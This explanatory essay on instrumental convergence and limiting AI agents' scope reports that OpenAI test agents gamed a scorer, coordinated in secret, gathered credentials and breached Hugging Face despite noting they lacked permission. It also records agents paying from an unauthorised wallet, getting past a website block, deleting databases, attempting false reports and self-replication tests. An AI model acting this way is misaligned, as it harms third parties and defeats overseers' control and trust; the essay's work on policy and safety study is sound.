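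Bostrom argued that even an agent with a limited goal could keep acquiring resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use spare resources to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each further check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking had no drawback for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so. The cloud agent could likewise run ever more detailed forecasts to confirm that the bill would stay below $80,000, and somebody would have to pay for the servers it used.

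Sia is in a hurry, so every detour to acquire resources delays her, whereas the paperclip agent has unlimited time and nobody charges it for what it uses. A deployer can give an agent a reason to acquire less by setting a deadline or by subtracting the cost of its computing power from the savings it reports. The deployer can also state what level of confidence is enough. An agent told to stop once two monthly invoices are below $80,000 has much less reason to keep checking than one told to make sure that the bill stays low.

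Short-term goals also weaken the argument, but merely discounting the future may not stop an agent from seeking resources. With γ at 0, an agent looks only at the reward on the next landing. If the two landings' rewards come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to choose either door, and the three rooms on the right do not affect its choice. Bostrom points out that an agent that merely discounts the future gives less weight to resources gained far in the future, but also to the future effort of getting them, so it might never have a reason to stop expanding. A fixed end date is therefore safer than a general preference for quick results.

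### What the argument supports as policy

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and the third and strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that only the third claim can support fears of extinction from power-seeking AI, and that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it. I think he's largely right about the theorems.

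A spending limit needs much less support than that. The company only has to believe that its agent may sometimes take more than the job requires, and that a limit costs little compared with what the agent could otherwise spend. The weaker claims are enough to justify a limit, even after accounting for every objection about costs and competing goals. Stronger measures, such as the proposed ban on certain long-term planning agents, need stronger evidence.

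The argument also helps identify which acquisitions to be suspicious of. Nearly every task involves acquiring something, so a rule against acquiring resources would prevent the cloud agent from doing its job. Temporary permission to read one department's billing records serves a particular step, and the agent stops needing it when the survey ends. There is no such end point when the agent requests an administrator's login in case it proves useful later, or keeps adding servers to a reserve for future analysis. This open-ended accumulation deserves a challenge even when the agent can truthfully say that it would help with the bill, because almost any resource would help with almost any goal.

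However, keeping options open is a poor target for a rule. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Their results suggest that, under most goals, the robot does better if it doesn't break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. In the cloud account, the same tendency would lead an agent to move an old archive to cheaper storage, as the company would want, instead of deleting it.

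## What agents have done beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is probably the best-documented case of agents exceeding their instructions, because OpenAI and outside investigators both read what the agents wrote as they worked. It is also evidence of how well training and instructions restrain an agent when taking something would help it.

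Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on the same day.

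### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off some of the safeguards its customers' agents run with, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The others, as far as the investigators could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

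Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could read. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

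Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have had a perfect score by submitting those flags. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that a grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

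The agents extended that search to Hugging Face, looking for records of earlier test runs. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Agents then turned to OpenAI's research systems and by July 19 had full administrator control of one cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

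### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The categories overlap:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
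| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing mark and had largely stopped trying to earn it as instructed.

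The third row is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Two thirds of these agents wanted generally useful access or credentials, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their task. This supports the claim that agents will sometimes gather resources because they may prove useful. But it is weak evidence about agents in general, since OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and then given it tasks that it couldn't complete.

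The agents also noted that they were exceeding their authorisation. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents could also identify an ethical problem, yet they usually carried on, which makes Thorstad's observation that GPT-4o refused a monstrous hypothetical plan much less reassuring.

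Ethical concerns changed what some agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents an obvious way to report problems would take little effort, but the benefit might be small because so few considered reporting them.

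### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

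Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Another alert on July 19 prompted an investigation that linked them to the intrusion on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI reports that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is an improvement, but staff had already received an alert in June and the test continued. Under a new company rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule seems at least as important as the monitoring.

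### Why persistence turned into trespass

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behavior that contributed to the incident: gaming the reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

Training had probably taught them some of this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time, but its tool offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Many of these tasks were impossible by accident, because a file was missing or a tool didn't work. A developer training at this scale can't easily find every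 broken task, and each one may reward an agent for going beyond what it was allowed to do.

OpenAI also reports that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and harness that customers get. If that holds up, an ordinary deployer faces a much lower risk than these events suggest. But the result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had also believed the test agents were isolated.

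The same pressure could arise in the cloud account. If the agent can safely save at most 12%, it has three months to pursue a 20% target with no approved way to reach it. The company could reduce the pressure by adding to the instructions that reporting a 12% saving, with reasons, would be acceptable.

### How a given goal became a shared one

When a task is impossible, no plan can achieve the given goal, so under the two-question test no aim can count as a subgoal of it. Learning how the scorer worked was therefore a self-set goal, even though the agents treated it as part of passing their test. Training may have made "get a passing mark" the agents' real goal, in which case the attack was a means to that end, but this would not make the aim any more authorised.

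Some agents moved further from their tasks. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that took these jobs often passed parts of them to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. OpenAI reports that one agent noticed what had happened: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

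The agents that most clearly set their own goals were those that gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The coordinator and its recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. One agent with a very large budget remaining hesitated, then agreed. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." No person had asked it to help other agents, and doing so could only make it less likely to finish its assigned task.

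The coordinator had no authority to assign work, because no person had given it the right to direct other agents. The agents that received its assignments may have thought it did. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks this habit spread to settings without the tool. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents can easily redirect an agent that treats any confident message as an instruction, and an attacker presumably could too.

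### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure whether agents could spread without human help. The benchmark tests four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% in 15 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine. Models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

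Those scores are now out of date, and the July agents are better evidence of agents' ability to obtain resources. They gained internet access, credentials and the use of other people's machines when no one was testing whether they could.

The agents also kept a project going without copying a model. The agent that started the message board had a limited budget. When another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first gave it its notes and research. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A safety test that checks only for copied weights would miss this kind of continuity. Separate budgets also offered less protection than OpenAI might have expected, because the agents pooled their work.

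### The other published cases

In September, OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later.

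During a test task that involved a payment, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and paid from that wallet. Its reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission, then decided the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the details were public and anyone could steal the money. In another case, a government website blocked a model's request for data. The model questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, then got past the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds.

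The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and whole databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of possible risks beforehand. The entry, which is partly an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting users' instructions and permissions.

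| Given goal | What the agent did | Who found out | Harm | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a test task | Paid from a wallet it had no permission to use | OpenAI, about three months later | Somebody else's money spent | Overreach for a given goal |
| Complete a research task | Got past a government website's block | OpenAI | Data taken without permission | Overreach for a given goal |
| Look up public data for a dashboard | Entered and changed internal systems | OpenAI | Live systems altered | Overreach for a given goal |
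| Grade another model's work | Tried to upload false reports of its findings | OpenAI | None known | Unclear |
| Various jobs for developers | Deleted files and databases | The users | Lost data | Error, or overreach |
| Pass a hacking test by a set route | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Servers breached, private code and data taken | Self-set goals that grew out of a given one |

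In the most common type of case, an agent oversteps while pursuing a goal it was given. In the wallet case, for example, paying was a legitimate subgoal and only the source of the money was wrong. A rule against self-set goals would not have prevented this, but a rule about whose money an agent may spend would have covered it.

The deletions are harder to classify. Deleting a live database is an error if the agent mistook it for an old copy, but overreach if the agent knew it was live and deleted it to finish a clean-up. Determining which happened requires the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, which public reports often leave out.

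None of these cases involves an agent gathering money or computing power for a long-term plan of its own. The closest is the July agents' work for their group, and even that began with a shared aim of passing a test. It is troubling, however, that agents in the wallet, hospital and Hugging Face cases asked themselves whether they were allowed to do something and then convinced themselves that they were. A limit that relies on an agent's own judgment of its permissions is therefore weakest when the agent has a strong incentive to conclude that it has permission.

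### What the published cases leave out

These cases can't show which company's agents behave worst. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents found in public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. The difference mostly reflects how much each company had published in the documents METR's search found, and a company that never examined its agents' records would have no incidents listed.

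Developers also choose what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, which the company had not disclosed when outsiders exposed it. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already described. SiliconANGLE notes that the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, went through a conventional security process because it had compromised two companies' systems. Misconduct that does not breach anyone's security can therefore remain unknown to the public even when the developer knows about it.

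Outsiders have found more by looking at the websites that agents visited. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more sites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they exposed one user's access key. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped a testing environment, and that the companies largely blamed operational mistakes and impossible tasks.

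Far fewer cases are documented from ordinary work than from tests. Developers keep full transcripts of their tests and can search them again when they learn what to look for, which is how OpenAI found several of its cases. A small company with an agent in its cloud account will notice a missing database, but it may never notice that the agent started an unnecessary server or opened a file it had no reason to read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which excludes sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent dramatic behavior in tests and obvious damage in real use.

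They also give little idea of how often agents misbehave. Over 90% of the agents already active on the July message board joined the attack, but only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. The others may have misbehaved too. The same part of the internal service held almost 19 million other entries, and a sample suggested that agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks had created more than 90% of them.

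Almost everything known about the agents' motives in July comes from their written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its later Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehavior. If agents running on such a model carried out a similar attack, investigators might be able to establish what the agents took but not why they took it.

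## Rules on the aims an agent may take up unasked

Some of the agents in the July attack noticed that they had no permission and carried on anyway. By then OpenAI had published its Model Spec, which prohibited its models from gathering credentials as an end in itself and from going beyond what the user had authorised. The Model Spec contains some of the most specific rules any developer has written about goals that nobody assigned.

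### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

In the edition of the Model Spec dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) allowed a model to pursue only goals that its instructions entail. A clause headed "No other objectives" lists aims that a model must not adopt:

- earning revenue for OpenAI or another model provider
- preserving itself, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources
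- enforcing the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing

This is a root-level rule, so no developer or user can switch it off. However, a model may consider these things when doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. On its own, that exception would be very broad, since an agent can truthfully call almost any resource instrumental.

A separate clause narrows the gap by banning certain high-risk activities, including hacking, resource acquisition and starting sub-agents, unless the model's instructions explicitly authorise them. The cloud agent therefore needs permission as well as a good reason before it can seek an administrator's login. However, the clause doesn't define resource acquisition, and renting one server for an hour to test a cheaper setup presumably shouldn't need the same permission as stockpiling fifty.

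The ban is part of a longer rule on scope, under which the agent and the user must share an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop and ask. The product's design can settle these limits, or the agent can negotiate them with the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything.

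OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check. Its suggested fields might look like this for the cloud bill:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Read billing reports; stop and restart servers |
| latest_time | Three months from today |
| max_cost | $500 |
| tool_constraints | Delete nothing; sign no contracts |
| additional_details | Leave the payroll system and the website alone |

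Every scope must include an end time, when the agent stops until somebody agrees to a new scope. This would keep the cloud agent from watching the bill forever. The agent must also stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the agent should tell the user and wait for approval.

OpenAI applies the same restraint to good causes. A model may advise a user about a dispute with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It also may not act directly to benefit humanity, OpenAI's stated mission, unless somebody instructs it to. Without this rule, an agent could justify almost any overreach as being for the good of humanity.

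The rules still leave much to the agent's judgment. It should follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, and avoid asking trivial questions. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should choose the action with the least expected irreversible harm. For the cloud agent, that usually means stopping a server instead of deleting it.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Several of the changes add restrictions, although this explanation could be read as an invitation to take more initiative.

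Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, was fundamentally unchanged. He also found a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. For example, a cloud agent that isn't allowed to delete a server couldn't ask a sub-agent to delete it. Shrinking the server until it is useless would arguably break the rule too.

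The new edition also includes a root-level duty to support human oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article comparing the August and October editions, explains that a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, even if it is confident they are wrong. The August edition already barred models from aiming to evade shutdown but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

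OpenAI loosened the rules, at least formally, by moving the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he mentions the view that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. According to 日本時事新聞, a model still needs explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user far beyond what the request implies, or harms other people beyond what social norms accept. An instruction to "cut the bill whatever it takes" would therefore not authorise the agent to take a customer's service offline, because it doesn't give specific permission for that harm.

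New rules on context limit what an agent may infer from past conversations. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the company once asked the agent to delete an old test server, that request wouldn't give it permission to delete the next one.

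Mowshowitz quotes a related passage saying that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This may be the most useful passage in the new edition for self-set goals. The cloud agent may correctly predict that the company would be glad to cancel its unused licences. That prediction is a good reason to suggest cancelling them, but it doesn't give the agent permission to do so.

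Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with difficult cases. This seems true of one that Cornelißen describes, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so almost anyone would ask. A bill from a regular supplier that had risen by 15% would be a harder and more useful example.

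OpenAI has issued eight editions of the Spec since May 2024, two of them since August 2026. A company that bases a contract or policy on the detailed scope rules of 2025 should name the edition.

### Anthropic leaves more to judgment

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution also has firm limits. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give very high priority to not seeking power in unauthorised ways and to avoiding high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Anthropic also counts staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do as part of good professional conduct.

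The two approaches can lead to different results for the exposed storage folder. OpenAI's 2025 rules put closing it outside the agent's scope, however sensible the fix may be. Under Anthropic's constitution, the answer depends partly on whether the company would prohibit the fix if asked. It probably wouldn't, so the outcome depends on how much weight Claude gives to the professional norm about scope.

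Asking what people would prohibit covers acts that nobody thought to list, such as signing a three-year contract. But the agent has to predict the answer, and the reviewing model in Anthropic's auto mode sometimes inferred consent that the user had not given.

Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to wind work down or get a person's attention if it notices that no human knows a process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a settled question. OpenAI's compulsory end date is easier to enforce, but Anthropic's instruction could help earlier if the cloud agent met its target in the first month and then started making ever more detailed forecasts.

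Both companies rule out whistleblowing on the model's own initiative, though Anthropic presents this as its position for now. If the cloud agent discovered that the manager who gave it the job was charging private servers to the company, it could raise this with the manager or decline to continue, but it could not write to the police. This is uncomfortable, but an agent that was allowed to report could misread an invoice and accuse an innocent person. OpenAI's new edition asks models to raise concerns through proper channels where they exist, so a deployer could give the agent someone besides the manager to contact.

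### Codex's Persistent mode

Persistent mode, which OpenAI was testing in August 2026, would let Codex keep working after finishing its assigned task. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) describes three parts found in the code: a setting that lets the agent run for longer, a feature called "Proactivity" that tells it to create follow-up tasks, and a tool that lets it message the user unprompted, which it should do "sparingly". The user can put the agent to sleep.

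*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* examines the instructions that OpenAI wrote for the model. Headlines called the agent "always-on", but it would spend much of its time asleep:

1. After finishing its work, the agent writes itself a note with the goal, the latest status, the conditions for completion and the time of the next check.
2. It sleeps for one to three minutes if something is likely to happen soon, or longer if progress is slow.
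3. When it wakes, it reads the note and checks what has changed.
4. If it finds useful work within its authority, it does it. Otherwise it goes back to sleep.
5. It messages the user only when there is something substantial to report.

The article illustrates this with an invented example. Codex fixes an unreliable software test, then resumes several times over an afternoon to check whether the fix holds on the project's shared test system. Once everything passes, it tells the user and mentions two similar risks in the same file. It asks whether to fix those too, because the original request covered only one test.

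One sentence in OpenAI's instructions sets the rule: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." The agent's technical permissions also stay the same. But the sentence is part of a prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

The two articles also describe the approval rule differently. According to *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, anything outside the user's system needs approval. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* limits this to outside changes that the user hasn't already authorised. The difference would matter for the cloud account, where the company controls the servers but the provider owns them. Under the first version, the agent might have to ask before switching off any server, while under the second, the company's original instruction would probably be enough.

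If the user asks for continuing monitoring, the agent may not end the job early, so the cost has no natural limit. An agent that checked every one to three minutes would make 480 to 1,440 checks a day, which would cost $24 to $72 at five cents each. The agent should check less often when little is happening, but nobody can tell in advance how much less often.

An agent that writes its own task list is also an attractive target for prompt injection. Codex reads standing instructions from a file in the project it is working on, so an attacker could plant a follow-up task there. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* notes that a recent version of Codex no longer accepts such instructions from projects the user hasn't marked as trusted.

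OpenAI said in August that it had no immediate plans to launch the mode, and in early September it still had the setting disabled on its servers. An earlier and less ambitious product, ChatGPT Pulse, prepared a personal briefing every morning and lasted nine months before OpenAI retired it in June 2026. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* attributes this to stale topics, badly timed notifications and a format that gave users more to read without getting anything done for them. Persistent mode might finish more work than Pulse did, but it would face the same difficulty knowing what people want next. Gizmodo likewise thought Proactivity's usefulness would depend heavily on how well the agent predicts this.

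### A self-set goal carries no new authority

The agent gains no new permissions by adopting a goal of its own. The 2025 Model Spec supports this principle in its ranking of messages, which puts a model's own earlier messages at the bottom with tool outputs and gives them no authority to instruct the model. A follow-up task in a Persistent mode note is therefore not an instruction, even though the agent may read it much like one when it wakes.

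The note could still widen the job by accident. Suppose the cloud agent summarises its goal as "reduce the company's IT spending". The next time it wakes, the unused licences fall within the written goal, although nobody decided to include them. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* recommends that users have the agent also record its scope of authorisation. It would be safer still for the harness to insert the company's original instruction each time the agent wakes, so that the agent cannot paraphrase it.

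Like Yang's ban on added permissions, this principle gives little protection if the company's login already allows too much access. The company has to distinguish between what the login makes possible and what the agent is permitted to do with it.

### A proposal instead of a change

A self-set goal may also lead the agent to propose something, but not to change anything outside its own workspace. It may draft a letter cancelling the licences, for example, but it may not send it. Applied to the cloud account, the two principles give these results:

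| What the agent wants to do | May it go ahead unasked? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off an idle test server | Yes | It serves the given goal and is within scope |
| Cancel unused software licences | No, it may propose this | They are on a different bill |
| Close a storage folder open to the internet | No, it should report it at once | Nobody asked for security work, and customers may need the folder |
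| Sign a three-year discount deal | No, it may propose this | It could serve the goal, but a login is not authority to sign |
| Keep checking the bill for another year | No, it should ask for a new scope | The job has ended |

The storage folder is the hardest of these cases. If a stranger is downloading customer records on a Saturday night, a report that nobody reads until Monday is a poor response. An exception for emergencies seems reasonable, but the agent would decide what counts as one. The agent in the wallet case decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned", which suggests how loosely an agent could apply such an exception.

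A better solution is to authorise the response in advance. The company could add, "If you find a folder open to the internet, make it private and tell us." The fix would then be part of the goal the agent was given. This works only for foreseen emergencies, but many likely emergencies are common to most companies, so a deployer could start from a standard list.

### Harm done by reading alone

ChatGPT Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, lets an idle agent use read-only access to look for ways to help. This fits the second principle well, since the agent can find ideas without changing anything, though reading can also do harm.

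OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks an assistant about a tax credit and gives it their income and social security number. The assistant finds a page that offers instant verification if it visits a web address containing those details. Visiting the address would technically be a request to read something, but it would also send the details to whoever runs the site. The Spec therefore lists web requests containing sensitive data as side effects, alongside deleting files and sending emails.

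In the cloud account, even reading data could be expensive. Providers often charge to retrieve data from cheap long-term storage. At three cents a gigabyte, an agent that read a 200-terabyte archive to see whether anybody still needed it would spend $6,000, nearly a third of the monthly saving it was meant to find. The agent might also read the payroll database to find out why a server was idle. Everybody's salary would then be in its context window and could end up in a report.

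Reading can also affect outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and exposed a user's access key. A read-only agent therefore still needs limits on which data it may open, how much it may retrieve and where it may send requests. For the cloud bill, the agent could start with billing reports and records of how busy each server is, and ask before opening the files themselves.

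### Whether models know when to step in

One argument for letting agents take initiative is convenience. Some jobs take a minute of work and ten minutes of waiting, and a person running several at once has to remember which ones need attention. According to Gizmodo, users already complain that Codex sometimes stops before finishing a task. An agent may also notice things that no one thought to ask about. If an agent whose instructions mentioned only a company's bill found the company's customer records on the open internet, most companies would want it to tell them.

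The case for restraint depends on how often agents misjudge what people want. The benchmark ProAgentBench used more than 28,000 real events to test whether models could tell when to offer help. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports that the best accuracy was 64.4%. That figure can be misleading, because if people wanted help in 60% of cases, a model that always interrupted would score 60%. It also combines unwanted interruptions with missed chances to help, and one can do much more harm than the other.

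A rough calculation shows why even this level of accuracy might be good enough for proposals. Suppose that 64.4% of an agent's interventions are right, which is a simplification because the benchmark also counts correct decisions to stay silent. If a good intervention is worth *b* and a bad one costs *c*, intervening pays on average when

0.644 × *b* > 0.356 × *c*, or roughly *b* > 0.55 × *c*.

If a good idea saves the company $2,000 and a bad proposal might waste $10 of somebody's time, proposing ideas is worth about $1,284 on average. If the agent instead acts without asking and a bad idea causes a $50,000 outage, the company loses about $16,500 on average. Better judgment would improve both results, but with these figures the agent would have to be right more than 96% of the time for acting unasked to save the company money on average.

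However, proposals take time to review. A person who receives twenty a day will stop reading them carefully, and people tend to approve most of what agents ask for anyway. It would help if agents collected minor ideas into a weekly list and sent only urgent ones immediately.

### Whether published standards govern behavior

Both cases assume that an agent will do roughly what its developer's standard describes, but OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the same of the new edition. Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct is still a draft.

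The July attack shows how large the difference can be. The "No other objectives" clause had been public for more than eight months when many of the attackers set out to gather credentials. Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how OpenAI's ordinary products behave. But the agent that paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet belonged to a publicly available model family, and the 2025 rules on scope would also have prohibited that payment.

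More encouragingly, OpenAI found that its agents attack outside systems far less often when they run with customers' instructions and harness. This is evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the written standard. Measuring that effect would require comparing two versions of a model, only one of them trained on the relevant clause, on the same tasks with the same tools.

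A standard can be useful even when models don't reliably follow it, because it gives outsiders a definite rule to compare an agent's conduct with, and deployers can copy its wording into their own instructions or contracts. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, and Cornelißen suggests it as a template even for teams that use other companies' models. A small company could take the scope record from the 2025 edition, fill in its five fields before handing over the cloud login, and have software enforce the cost limit and the deadline.

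## Rules on creating sub-agents

A scope record describes what one agent may do. If the cloud agent starts a sub-agent for each of the company's twelve departments, the company also needs to know which limits the sub-agents inherit. A $500 cost limit might cover all thirteen agents together or allow $500 for each.

### How an agent starts a sub-agent

An agent normally starts a sub-agent by calling a tool. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes a process that would run like this for the cloud bill:

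1. The main agent calls the tool and writes a task message, such as "List the marketing department's idle servers and their monthly cost".
2. The harness checks its limits on sub-agents and starts a new loop with a fresh context window.
3. The sub-agent receives the task message, any standing instructions and a set of tools. Unless somebody has configured it differently, it gets most of the main agent's tools and the same permission settings.
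4. The sub-agent does the work. Its tokens count towards the same usage limits as the main agent's.
5. It sends back a final report, and the main agent carries on from there.

Sub-agents save time when parts of a job don't depend on one another. They also keep clutter out of the main agent's context window, because a sub-agent can read thousands of lines of server logs and return one paragraph. A deployer can give a sub-agent fewer tools than the main agent, or run it on a cheaper model.

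The marketing sub-agent doesn't see the main agent's earlier conversation with the company. If the company said there that the payroll server must stay on, the sub-agent won't know unless the main agent includes this in the task message. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach a sub-agent. Most sub-agents in Claude Code also lack the tool for asking the user questions, so one that is unsure about a server has to guess or raise the question in its report.

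Claude Code and Codex, the two main coding agents, differ on whether an agent may create sub-agents unasked. Claude Code does so on its own initiative when a task seems to suit a sub-agent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex documentation as of June 2026, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) reports that a release that month kept this default and added two settings, one that forbids sub-agents and one that lets Codex start them whenever it judges them useful.

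### Copies, peers and agents from other companies

Claude Code can also start a fork, which is a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far. A fork would have the information about the payroll server, but it would also inherit any misunderstanding or planted instruction already in the conversation. Forking differs from the self-replication that RepliBench tests for, because the fork runs on the developer's computers like any other session, without copying the model's weights.

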